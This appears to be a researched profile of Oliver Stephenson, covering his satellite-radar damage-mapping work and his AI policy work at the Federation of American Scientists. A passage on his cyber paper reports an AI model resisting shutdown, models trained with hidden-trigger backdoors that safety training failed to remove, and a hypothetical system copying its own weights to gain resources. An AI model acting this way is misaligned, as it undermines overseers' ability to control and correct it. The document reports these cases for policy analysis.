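# Oliver Stephenson: from geophysics to AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists

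## How did Oliver Stephenson, a geophysicist, come to work on AI policy?

Oliver (Ollie) Stephenson is a geophysicist from Devon, England, who left earthquake research for science policy in 2022 and later became associate director for AI and emerging technology policy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington. Manhattan Project scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, according to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), an FAS report on nuclear weapons. They believed that people with technical training have an ethical duty to see that their work benefits humanity. FAS still analyses nuclear weapons and, according to *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team*, also works to bring science and technology into a wide range of other policy areas.

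Stephenson earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in experimental and theoretical physics at the University of Cambridge, according to his FAS biography, and spent time at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he became interested in how materials fracture. He then turned to earthquakes because he wanted to apply science to practical problems, according to the American Geosciences Institute (AGI), a federation of geoscience societies, in *Oliver Stephenson Named 2022-2023 AGI Fisher Congressional Fellow*. He joined the Seismological Laboratory of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), received a master's degree in geophysics in 2019 and defended his doctoral thesis on 2 August 2022. Mark Simons was his advisor and Nadia Lapusta his co-advisor.

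Much of his research used interferometric synthetic aperture radar, or InSAR. A satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. Researchers can then compare echoes from different passes over the same place to measure movements of a few millimetres over months or years. In his thesis, *Investigating the Earthquake Cycle on Multiple Temporal and Spatial Scales* (2023), Stephenson used InSAR to map ground motion across nearly a million square kilometres around the Makran subduction zone, near the border of Iran and Pakistan, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. In another chapter, he used simulations rather than satellite data to test whether a large earthquake could break through the slowly creeping section of the San Andreas Fault, which seismologists generally regard as a barrier. He found that it could under a range of physically reasonable conditions.

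He also studied the magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 earthquakes that struck near Ridgecrest, in the Mojave Desert, in July 2019. With Eric Fielding of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, he examined whether the shaking had triggered movement on the Garlock fault, which runs some 150 miles across southern California. They found a stretch about three miles long where the two sides had crept past each other by around an inch. Stephenson wrote about this for general readers in *How the Ridgecrest Earthquakes Broke the Earth*. When the creep drew a good deal of press attention, he added a note at the top to explain that it did not mean a major earthquake was about to happen on the Garlock.

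### Finding collapsed buildings from orbit

Stephenson came to AI through part of his thesis, a method for mapping damaged buildings after a disaster. The work began in 2019 in CMS270, a Caltech class that connected scientists with AI experts, where he helped develop a way to locate collapsed buildings, according to a Caltech news item about his fellowship. Richard Murray, a Caltech professor of control and dynamical systems, had set up the class with Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stephenson and six co-authors eventually published the method in *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (Stephenson, Köhne and colleagues, 2021). He led the writing and shared the coding and analysis. In the paper, they thank both Murray and Schmidt for help with the method's early development.

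After an earthquake, emergency services need to know quickly where the worst damage is, and roads and telephone lines may be out. Photographs from space help only in daylight and under clear skies. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it offers a measure of how much a patch of ground has changed between two passes. That measure is coherence. If Γ₁ and Γ₂ stand for the echoes on the two passes, each recording both the strength of the wave and its phase (its position in the cycle), then the coherence γ is

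γ = |⟨Γ₁Γ₂*⟩| / √(⟨|Γ₁|²⟩⟨|Γ₂|²⟩)

where the angle brackets mean an average over neighbouring pixels and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. A value of 1 means that the two echoes match perfectly, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. A concrete building that stands untouched stays close to 1. Open water, whose surface changes in less than a second, drops to around 0. When a building collapses it scatters the radar differently, and coherence falls.

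But coherence also falls when a farmer ploughs a field, when it rains or snows, or when cars in a car park move. The existing method, coherence change detection, compared one pair of images from before the earthquake with one pair that straddled it, and flagged every place where coherence had dropped by more than a threshold. An analyst chose the threshold by eye, usually a single one for the whole map. If the "before" pair happened to cover a fortnight when a field was undisturbed, later farm work could look like earthquake damage.

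Stephenson and his co-authors replaced the single comparison with a forecast for each place, based on that place's history. They used images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European Space Agency radar satellites whose archive is free to download, and divided the ground into patches of about 50 by 70 metres. For each patch, they calculated the coherence between each pair of consecutive images taken before the earthquake. They then trained a recurrent neural network on these sequences. Such a network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps, which suits it to forecasting the next value.

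The forecast has two parts: a mean μ, the most likely next value, and a standard deviation σ, the spread to expect around it. The spread follows a bell curve, which runs to infinity in both directions, whereas coherence stops at 0 and 1. The researchers therefore first stretched the coherence onto an unbounded scale with the formula x = ln(γ²/(1 − γ²)). Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all patches and all dates before the earthquake:

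½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term grows with σ, so a network that always forecast a wide spread would score badly. The second term becomes large when a narrow forecast is wrong. Together they push the network to forecast a narrow spread for a stable rooftop and a wide one for a field that changes with every harvest.

Once the satellite has passed over after the earthquake, the rest is arithmetic. For each patch the method computes

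z = (μ − x)/σ

which is the number of standard deviations by which the observed coherence falls short of the forecast. A high z marks probable damage. Two patches in and around Sarpol-e-Zahab, an Iranian town that a magnitude 7.3 earthquake hit in November 2017, show the difference this makes. In a badly damaged neighbourhood coherence had been high and steady, and the value after the earthquake lay about 19 standard deviations below the forecast. Over a farm field coherence had also dropped substantially, enough for the older method to show raised damage values. But that field's coherence had always swung about, and its z came out small.

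The network's training uses no damage reports. This matters because detailed surveys of wrecked buildings often appear months after a major earthquake, and a classifier trained on wrecked buildings in one region may not work in another.

The team measured the methods' performance on Amatrice, the Italian town that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake largely destroyed in August 2016. The European Union's Copernicus emergency service had graded every building there. Stephenson and his co-authors counted a patch as truly damaged if damaged buildings covered at least a third of it. They set each method's threshold so that precision (the share of flagged patches that really are damaged) counted twice as much as recall (the share of damaged patches that the method flags). They reasoned that rescue teams are few and should go where damage is most certain. The neural network method and the older method then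 had almost the same precision, 0.72 and 0.71, but recall was 0.56 for the neural network method and 0.38 for the older one. For every hundred damaged patches, the neural network method raised roughly 22 false alarms and the older method 16.

This is a solid gain, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one town, and the team chose the thresholds using the same data it used to score them, which inflates the scores of both methods. However, Stephenson and colleagues point out that Sentinel-1 had less than two years of images of Amatrice before the earthquake, taken at irregular intervals, and they think the result is probably a lower bound for that area. With less than a year of images, the quality of the map varied widely. They also acknowledge that the method may miss a damaged building that stands alone and is smaller than about 25 by 25 metres, which includes most detached houses.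 In Sarpol-e-Zahab, the new method removed false alarms in the fields, but inside the town it flagged more places than the older method, including some where United Nations analysts had recorded no damage. The data were not enough to determine whether these were errors or damage the analysts had overlooked.

According to AGI, NASA was incorporating the method into its disaster response products by 2022. The agency had funded part of the research, and co-author Sang-Ho Yun worked at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the closing chapter of his thesis, Stephenson wrote that nobody could be sure the method would perform as well elsewhere, and he called for a global set of well-surveyed disasters to test it on. He also proposed interviewing disaster responders to learn what they needed from a map, since a product would be of little use unless it reached emergency managers in time, in a form they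 understood, from people they already knew.

That last concern is close to policy work. But his technical experience of AI came from training a small network to do one job with satellite data, which taught him that a good score in one town does not guarantee a good score in the next. The large language models that later dominated AI policy are a different kind of system, though he did suggest transformers, the architecture they use, as a possible upgrade for the damage mapper.

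### Outside the laboratory

Stephenson spent much of his doctorate explaining science to other people. In the acknowledgements he thanked Simons for "tolerating my wayward focus". In an appendix of advice to other students, he admitted that he had spent significant time on things unlikely to help his main projects, including a reading group on the history of climate science and a class on sustainability.

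The largest of these ventures was Caltech Letters, a website started in 2017 where the university's researchers write about their work for the public. Its stated aims are to give outsiders a view of research and to give researchers practice in writing short, readable articles. Stephenson's author's note on the site calls him a cofounder and former editor-in-chief, though AGI credits him with founding it. The site published more than fifty articles while he was a student, and he put its readership in the hundreds of thousands. He also helped to establish ComSciCon-Los Angeles, a regional branch of a national science communication conference for graduate students. *Attend ComSciCon-LA*, a participant's account of the first meeting, describes two days of talks and exercises with doctoral students from Caltech and three University of California campuses, including an improvised one-minute research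 pitch to an imaginary audience drawn at random.

Stephenson first had direct contact with lawmakers through Lucy Jones, a seismologist who spent three decades at the United States Geological Survey and became California's best-known public voice on earthquakes. He joined Jones and other graduate students in lobbying policymakers on earthquake safety, though AGI does not specify the measures. Jones calls the work of getting research to the people who can use it "science activation". She told Samuels (2024), in *Seismology for Society*, that scientists get funding to do research but almost none for this work. She also said that people act on a risk when a story engages their emotions and they believe their action will make a difference; data alone persuades few people besides scientists. The interview does not mention Stephenson, but he used the term "science activation" in his thesis when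 he thanked Jones for her example and for showing him the value of combining science with storytelling.

Stephenson then took part in Voices for Science, a twelve-month programme in which the American Geophysical Union, the main American society for Earth and space scientists, trains researchers to speak to decision makers, journalists and the public. He spoke with congressional staff about geoscience and studied how California regulates energy, looking for fairer and more effective ways to deal with climate change. He wrote that the programme convinced him policy was the right next step.

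Around the time he left, Stephenson told Caltech that the pandemic had shown him both how science can improve decisions and what happens when governments leave it out, and he spoke of "enormous inequities in outcomes". He said government needs well-meaning, accountable people who have the best information, and he wanted to supply that information. On the last page of his thesis, he wrote that "there are no natural disasters", because the decisions of people with power determine who dies and which buildings fall. On this view, a better damage map helps only after the important choices, about building codes and where people live, have gone wrong. This is an argument for a seismologist to go into politics, and Stephenson drew that conclusion for himself in the thesis's final sentence.

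The Caltech item lists AI as one of Stephenson's three policy interests, alongside climate change and preparation for natural hazards, but nothing here gives AI special emphasis. The item describes that interest broadly, as the ways in which AI will shape society. Caltech published it before he moved to Washington in September 2022, and so before the release of ChatGPT that November made AI a pressing subject in Congress. He was interested in AI early, but he went to Washington as a scientist with a general case for using evidence in government, and specialised in AI only later.

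### A year in the Senate

Stephenson came to AI policy through the William L. Fisher Congressional Geoscience Fellowship, which AGI has run since 1998. Each year, the fellowship places one geoscientist on the staff of a member of Congress or a congressional committee for twelve months from September. AGI requires applicants to hold a doctorate in the geosciences by the time they start, but not to have policy experience. An endowment named after Fisher, a geologist at the University of Texas at Austin, funds the fellowship, so the congressional office does not pay the fellow's salary. The fellow who started in September 2026 was to receive a stipend of $78,000 plus allowances.

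AGI fellows first attend an intensive course on how the legislative and executive branches work, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science organises for more than two dozen scientists and engineers on similar schemes. They then interview with senators, representatives and committees, and choose among the offers they receive. Stephenson went to the office of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. AGI's list of past fellows shows three others who worked for Markey before Stephenson did, two of them while Markey was still in the House of Representatives.

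FAS says Stephenson advised on science and technology policy on Capitol Hill, working on issues where AI meets national security, civil rights and environmental sustainability. The description doesn't mention geology. He held a geoscience fellowship, but at some point between applying for it and leaving Congress he became a technology adviser.

Markey was active on at least two of those subjects. In July 2023, in the last months of the fellowship year, he was pressing colleagues to adopt an amendment to the annual defence bill that would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Fox News reported that Kai Bird, the biographer of J. Robert Oppenheimer, had endorsed the legislation. Markey and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in the Senate on 1 February 2024, according to Markey's office. According to Senator Wyden's office (2024),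 the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a consortium on AI's environmental effects. It would also create a voluntary system for companies to report those effects and require a report to Congress with recommendations.

Both bills overlap with Stephenson's portfolio, but he may have worked on either of them or on neither. FAS describes his work by subject and names no bill, and a senator's office has many staff who could have worked on the bills. The environmental bill also appeared about five months after a twelve-month fellowship begun in September 2022 would have ended.

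There is no public record of what Stephenson did for about a year and a half after the fellowship. His FAS biography lists FAS directly after Capitol Hill, without dates for either, so he may have stayed longer in Congress, joined FAS early in that period, or held another job in between. He held the FAS post by February 2025. On 11 February, he posted on the social network Bluesky that he had spoken with Politico about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its effect on the policy debate (Stephenson, 2025).

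## What was his job at FAS, and who did he work with?

Stephenson held the FAS post for at least fifteen months, counting from February 2025. FAS still described him as associate director in *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security published on 20 May 2026. It described another colleague in the acknowledgements as a former director, so it had evidently updated people's titles. By 18 June, FAS listed him as the former associate director in his biography, so he probably left in late May or early June. Two pieces on his page are dated 8 and 11 June, but FAS could have published them after he left. No announcement of his appointment, his departure or a later job has turned up.

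FAS describes his job as connecting technical expertise with policymaking, so that people adopt AI and other new technologies ethically and responsibly. His FAS page lists seven publications from March 2025 to June 2026. One is a public comment to the government on what became the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's plan for federal AI policy. The others are a memo proposing a national AI laboratory, two blog posts and three reports. The list doesn't reliably show what he wrote himself, because FAS puts joint work on each contributor's page. It also omits two papers on AI and cybersecurity that carry his name alone.

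He also spoke to journalists and at public events, and he recruited. In November 2025, Stephenson wrote on Bluesky that he was hiring a senior manager for AI safety and security policy. This person would turn technical findings about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, into proposals that officials could use. FAS's advertisement, *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, stressed the ability to spot a "policy window", when a briefing or public comment might influence a decision. Applicants needed at least six years' experience and enough technical understanding to judge the claims and limits of AI research. They also had to get on with people who approach AI policy from different directions, including safety, fairness and innovation. The post paid $110,000 to $135,000 and ran for one year, and any extension depended partly on funding.

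The new manager would report to the director of AI and emerging technology policy, so Stephenson was formally recruiting a colleague, not a deputy. FAS's *Meet our staff* listed Michael Depp as the manager and Prem M. Trivedi as the director by December 2026. The page gives no starting dates, and it is unclear whether either man overlapped with Stephenson. FAS was still expanding its safety work around the time he left. After publishing its face recognition report in May 2026, it advertised for a more junior manager at $75,000 to $90,000 in *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*.

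### Colleagues

Stephenson belonged to the small AI and emerging technology team. An FAS staff list shows Clara Langevin as senior manager for AI policy. According to her FAS biography, she previously led AI and machine learning work at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Brazil, an affiliate of the World Economic Forum. Her projects there covered AI in healthcare and farming and how public bodies buy AI systems. At FAS she worked on responsible adoption and on guidance about data ethics and transparency, and she commented on the face recognition report. Caroline Siegel Singh was manager for AI and emerging technology. *Converging Risks* thanks another team member, identified only as David.

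His other close colleagues worked in the Global Risk Program, which deals with threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. Jon Wolfsthal directed it until some time before May 2026. Yong-Bee Lim joined as associate director in March 2025, with a brief that included nuclear weapons and AI in national security (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). FAS now calls him a former associate director. Lim's expertise was in biosecurity and in how different risks combine. According to his FAS biography, he had been deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, another Washington think tank, and had held research positions at several government offices. Elliott Gunnell, who trained in the sociology of law at Lund University in Sweden, was one of the managers of the programme's AI project, according to his FAS page. Abhay Katoch, a visiting fellow, helped with its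 work on cybersecurity.

### AI and nuclear command

That project was the AI x Global Risk Nexus Project. Angela Kellett of FAS recalled in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that FAS ran it for eighteen months with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology and funded the work. Its premise was that specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and computer security were each discussing AI among themselves, without a shared vocabulary. FAS and FLI held six roundtables and gave six briefings to policymakers, and more than 300 people attended the workshops. According to its project page, FAS published six workshop memos between June 2025 and March 2026. It then published the final report.

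Stephenson's earliest known appearance on these subjects was a talk in April 2025. He announced on Bluesky that he would speak the following Monday at noon on "Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control in the Age of AI". The day and time match a webinar that Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, held on 28 April under a different title, *The Future at Stake* (2025). FAS and FLI were among the co-sponsors. Stephenson appeared as an AI policy expert alongside Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, and two speakers on nuclear issues. The hosts posted a recording but no written account of what each speaker argued.

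FAS's position at the time is clearer. On 27 February it had brought together thirty specialists to discuss nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. It published the results as *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). FAS thanks Gunnell and another colleague, Allie Maloney, for their work on the report but does not mention Stephenson, so the report is background to his talk and does not prove what he thought.

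The participants were fairly relaxed about AI in maintenance and logistics, but they worried about its use in decisions that people must make in minutes, with no time to check the output. Supporters hope that faster analysis will give a president longer to think, but several participants feared that leaders might instead feel they have to decide faster. There are other ways to gain time, such as changing military doctrine, but the participants knew of no official method for comparing the risks of these options with those of AI. They also worried that people often trust a machine's output even when they can see reasons not to. Four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what that requires.

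FAS recommended keeping AI away from the most sensitive functions, above all launch authority, and testing every AI proposal against simpler alternatives. It thought there was still time to set such rules because much of the American system was too old to run AI immediately.

Three months after the webinar, Stephenson wrote a few lines about nuclear command in a paper on cybersecurity. He wrote that hackers who broke into early-warning or launch systems could cause a catastrophic miscalculation, and he pointed to past false alarms, including cases where someone had accidentally fed a training scenario into live monitoring equipment.

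### His papers on AI and cyberattacks

That paper was one of two Stephenson wrote for participants to read before a roundtable of about fifty experts at the National Press Club in Washington on 17 July 2025. The two papers are the best evidence of his own thinking about AI and security. FAS published both in January 2026 in its report *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, together with a third by Chaudhry on how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that determine what an AI system can do, from theft.

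In the first paper, he tried to give AI researchers and security specialists a common set of facts. He argued that both groups make bad predictions about each other's fields. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that it was time to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five to ten years, and Stephenson noted that this had not happened. In 1997, a Princeton astrophysicist thought computers might need a century to beat the best human players at Go, but they needed about two decades.

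He then introduced the "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides a cyberattack into seven stages. The attacker gathers information on a target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting foothold, takes remote control, and steals data or causes damage. With this model, an analyst can ask more precisely which stages AI speeds up and where a defender could still stop the attack, since a system that writes excellent phishing emails may not help with the later stages.

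Stephenson also distinguished between AI that lets novices do what once took skill and AI that makes entirely new attacks possible. In either case, he thought spreading a capability quickly could reduce risk if it mostly helps defenders, while restrictions may work better if it mostly helps attackers. He did not claim to know which side would gain more, and he cited research concluding that the field is too varied for a single answer.

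This holds up well as a primer, though a few of the numbers are weak. His estimate that cybercrime would cost $23 trillion a year by 2027 came from a security company's website, and his figure that 91% of attacks begin with phishing came from a 2016 trade article. He also cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that the length of coding tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. That figure is out of date, as by November 2026 METR put the doubling time for its largely software tasks at about 3.6 months.

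The second paper dealt with the worst cases. Besides nuclear command, he named critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and the flow of public information as the targets where an attack could do the most harm. A 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory had already shown the danger to infrastructure, when thirty lines of code shook a 27-ton diesel generator to pieces.

He then described how AI might make such attacks worse, starting with the least speculative possibilities. AI could run familiar attacks faster than defenders can patch the flaws, or find unknown ones. Later, malware might carry its own AI model and adapt as it moved through a network. In the most extreme case, a system with badly specified goals would copy its own weights to another computer and hack to gain more resources. Stephenson treated two experiments as possible early signs of trouble. OpenAI's o3 model had resisted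 shutdown when this helped it finish a task. Anthropic had trained models to insert exploitable code when they met a hidden trigger, and standard safety training only made them better at hiding the behaviour. Still, he stressed that most extreme forecasts were uncertain and assumed abilities far beyond those of the models of July 2025. He added that defenders would have the same tools, and that forecasters should consider who would want to carry out a given attack.

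A less familiar part of the paper concerned attacks on AI models themselves. Many applications depend on a handful of models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one popular model can exploit it in all the applications built on it. Stephenson suggested that the government encourage the use of several suppliers, with plans for switching quickly if one model failed. His other four suggestions were to:

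- give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, more computing power and hiring authority;
- fund AI tools for cyber defence;
- encourage or require developers to test models for cyber risks before release;
- rehearse for attacks driven by AI agents.

Those four, but not the one about several suppliers, reappear among the eight policy options in the body of the January 2026 report. His paper may well have influenced the list, but the list is not his alone. FAS says it drew the options from the roundtable and later analysis, and it thanks Lim, Gunnell and Katoch as well as Stephenson for their contributions.

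The experts at the roundtable thought that attackers had been slow to take up AI because phishing and stolen passwords already paid well. They worried more about weak security at AI companies and the government's lack of "translation capacity", meaning the ability to understand what new AI systems can do and act on it. Most of the expertise is in a few private companies, and participants feared that CAISI had too few staff to close the gap. Stephenson's job at FAS was also to close this gap, on a much smaller scale.

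### *Converging Risks*

FAS launched the project's final report in May 2026 at a gala in the International Spy Museum, where Revanur, Stephenson's fellow speaker from the nuclear webinar, received an award. Lim led the work on *Converging Risks*, and Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab was senior adviser. FAS lists seven other core team members, with Stephenson first. Five of the seven worked in communications or government affairs, so he and Gunnell were the only policy specialists besides Lim. The opening chapter, on what kind of technology AI is, also overlaps heavily with his first cyber paper. He may have written much of it, but the chapters have no bylines.

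In that chapter, FAS sorts opinion about AI into three camps, which differ mainly over who or what is acting. The first sees AI as a mirage. It sees the actors as companies and investors who oversell a limited product, and the dangers as fraud, wasted money and distracted governments. The second sees AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and the actors as the people and organisations that use it. It expects large changes over decades, with trouble where institutions rely on capable but brittle systems. The third thinks AI systems may become actors themselves and escape human control.

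FAS does not choose between them. It points out that every policy already assumes one of these futures, and it wants officials to state that assumption, say what evidence would change their minds and ask whether that evidence will arrive in time. The last question is the hard one because governments may get the policy wrong if they act early, but may be unable to correct course if they wait for proof.

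Better testing would help, but FAS acknowledges that current tests can't settle much. Doing well on the American law school entrance exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, and a high score on virology questions doesn't prove that it could help someone do harmful biological work. Low scores can also mislead, since some dangers appear only when people connect a model to other tools.

To organise its recommendations, FAS borrows a formula from national security:

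risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability is the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the damage that follows. Because the terms multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the overall risk, so a government that cannot slow the progress of AI can still protect its power grid or prepare its hospitals. FAS acknowledges that the formula is not a precise model, and it fits the third camp's fears least well. If weak oversight allows an AI system to escape control, the vulnerability has produced the threat, and an analyst cannot estimate the two separately.

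The recommendations start with expertise inside government, so that agencies can check companies' claims for themselves. On top of that, FAS proposes:

- better testing and early warning of dangerous capabilities;
- controls on the models themselves, including security for their weights;
- independent review of high-risk uses, such as military decision support;
- support for defensive uses of AI, with limits on access to capabilities that favour attackers;
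- plans for recovery when prevention fails.

FAS presents these as useful whichever future comes about. That claim is most convincing for the government expertise and the testing, which a sceptic would want as a defence against hype and a pessimist as a warning system. It is harder to accept for limits on access to powerful models, because someone in the first camp could see those as a distraction, and FAS conducts most of its analysis from the standpoint of the other two camps.

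## What did he want the federal government to do about AI?

Most of the federal proposals Stephenson worked on at FAS would have helped the government test and understand AI systems itself. They appeared in a public comment in March 2025, a response to the AI Action Plan that July, and a memo in February 2026 proposing a national AI laboratory. FAS lists all three among his publications but wrote them as an institution, using "we", so it is unclear which ideas were his.

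Politico interviewed Stephenson in February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap model that seemed to rival expensive American ones. He said DeepSeek had captured public attention in a way he had not seen "since maybe ChatGPT", and that this had made policymakers in Washington and elsewhere focus on AI again. He said countries that race to develop AI will spend less time on safety, and he thought everyone should be "pretty concerned" about that. He also expected opposition to AI's energy use to become more organised, particularly at local level.

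The new administration was firmly committed to the race. In its advice to the White House, FAS argued that testing, security and reliability would help the United States win, and did not argue against the race itself.

### The March 2025 comment

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. FAS replied on 24 March with *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), a set of 22 recommendations. Many summarized memos from earlier FAS projects, and they ranged from a visa for AI company founders to a drive to produce 100,000 more teaching graduates a year.

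FAS's longest proposal was for a national initiative on explainability, the study of why an AI system produces the output it does. FAS modelled the initiative on the Human Genome Project. The president would start it by executive order, and OSTP would coordinate it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, would lead the research, and NIST would develop standards and benchmarks. AI companies and universities would share data and give researchers access to advanced models.

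FAS also wanted the initiative to set "common tasks", well-defined problems with open data and an agreed way of scoring results. Research groups could then compete on the same problem and see which methods work. Other researchers would study which explanations help the people who use a system, since an account of a model's inner workings may be accurate but useless to a doctor. FAS called the investment needed modest but gave no figure.

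On security, its main proposals were:

- an early-warning system, in which developers would confidentially tell a government clearinghouse when a model showed dangerous new abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, modelled partly on aviation safety reporting;
- legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith;
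- a programme to test the biological capabilities of AI research tools, with a secure testing environment at the Department of Energy.

These proposals would have required little of AI companies. FAS wanted to place requirements on them mainly where the government was a customer, such as protections for outside researchers in federal contracts for generative AI. This made the package easier for a deregulating administration to accept. It also weakened the proposed early-warning system, which would have relied on companies to volunteer bad news about their own products, perhaps just before a launch.

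FAS applied the same approach to energy. It asked NIST and the Department of Energy to standardise how companies measure AI's demand for electricity and other resources, and suggested that developers report their figures voluntarily. Senator Markey's 2024 environmental bill had also combined NIST work with voluntary reporting, but FAS presented the idea as a way to stop power shortages from holding back American AI.

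In the comment, FAS also defended the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under President Biden to develop benchmarks, test the security of models and work with companies on standards. FAS argued that the institute's work would make foreign customers more willing to trust American systems, and pointed to its support from both parties in Congress and from industry. The administration kept the office but renamed it CAISI, as the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, noted in its commentary on the Action Plan.

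### What FAS made of the AI Action Plan

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. The 23-page document is by OSTP's director Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Biden administration had relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Trump's plan put more weight on selling American AI abroad, according to a 2025 commentary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

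Five days later, FAS gave the plan a mixed review in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). It welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability (a term it used much as it had used "explainability" in March), the proposed research on making AI systems robust and controllable, and the effort to build up the field of AI evaluation. The plan's proposals for scientific datasets and for AI in materials research resembled FAS's own. This does not show that FAS had persuaded the White House, because the White House had invited comments from everyone and other groups were pressing for similar research.

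FAS wanted the government to go further on interpretability. It argued that agencies should favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, and should sign research agreements with AI companies and specialist groups to look for faults in critical systems.

FAS's objections concerned state regulation and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the dangers of AI. The administration wanted NIST to remove the guide's references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. FAS said this would weaken the country's ability to lead on some of AI's most pressing social problems.

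The dispute over state AI rules had started before the plan came out. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but left it out of the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House then said that federal AI-related funding should not go to states whose "burdensome" AI rules would waste it, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

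The administration argued that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. Supporters also argue that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for the United States to compete, as the think tank American Action Forum explained in *The AI Action Plan*. Opponents reply that the policy could leave serious risks unregulated, and that states are where the country tries out new laws. The American Action Forum thought the plan would have limited influence without legislation and urged Congress to create a federal framework.

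FAS expressed concern about the provisions that inhibit state regulation. Avoiding a patchwork of state laws is a good reason for Congress to replace fifty sets of rules with one, but a weaker reason to press states to drop their rules before Congress has replaced them, since that may leave no rules at all. The effect of the provisions also depends largely on which state laws officials consider burdensome and which they consider prudent.

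The administration increased the pressure in December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration may challenge, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* by the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank. The Wilson Center also describes a proposed national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning, public services and their own purchasing. By the plan's first anniversary, the argument was partly about which powers a federal law should leave to the states.

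FAS also warned that the plan would remain aspirational without money, staff and clear deadlines, and that deep cuts across the government contradicted the plan's ambitions. Six months later, FAS proposed a new institution to do much of the technical work.

### The gap at the Department of Commerce

FAS published *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* on 5 February 2026. Nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST, the parent body of CAISI. The department is supposed to develop ways to evaluate AI models, find security risks, promote research on interpretability, shape international standards, encourage exports and control the export of sensitive technology.

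These jobs all need people who understand advanced AI. An official can't decide whether to put export controls on a chip or model without knowing what it makes possible. American negotiators will also struggle to persuade other countries to adopt a testing standard if the tests don't predict how a system behaves in use. FAS gave the example of jailbreaking, in which a user writes a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model needs to know how easily this could happen, but existing tests can't measure it reliably.

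Commerce has trouble hiring such people because federal rules slow recruitment and cap pay. According to FAS, new PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the cap that applies to the vast majority of government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Some also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

FAS's solution was a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. An agency pays for such a laboratory and sets its goals, but a university, non-profit or other outside organisation runs it and employs the staff, so it can hire outside the civil service rules. Unlike an ordinary contractor, an FFRDC has a long-term relationship with the agency and must work in the public interest and stay free of conflicts of interest.

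The best-known FFRDC is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA and which Stephenson knew from his doctorate. FAS used it to explain how the arrangement works. In 2011 the National Academies recommended that NASA begin a mission to bring samples back from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover, Perseverance, and had the laboratory build and operate it. Experts quoted in the memo believed that the best sponsors decide "the what" and leave the laboratory to work out "the how".

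### What the new laboratory would do

The first of FAS's four recommendations was that Commerce set up the National AI Laboratory, or NAIL, within two years. Under federal rules, Commerce would have to show that existing organisations can't meet its need and that Commerce has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. It would also have to provide reasonably steady funding and find a suitable organisation to run the laboratory. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House budget office would review the plan. Commerce's agreement with the laboratory could last up to five years before renewal.

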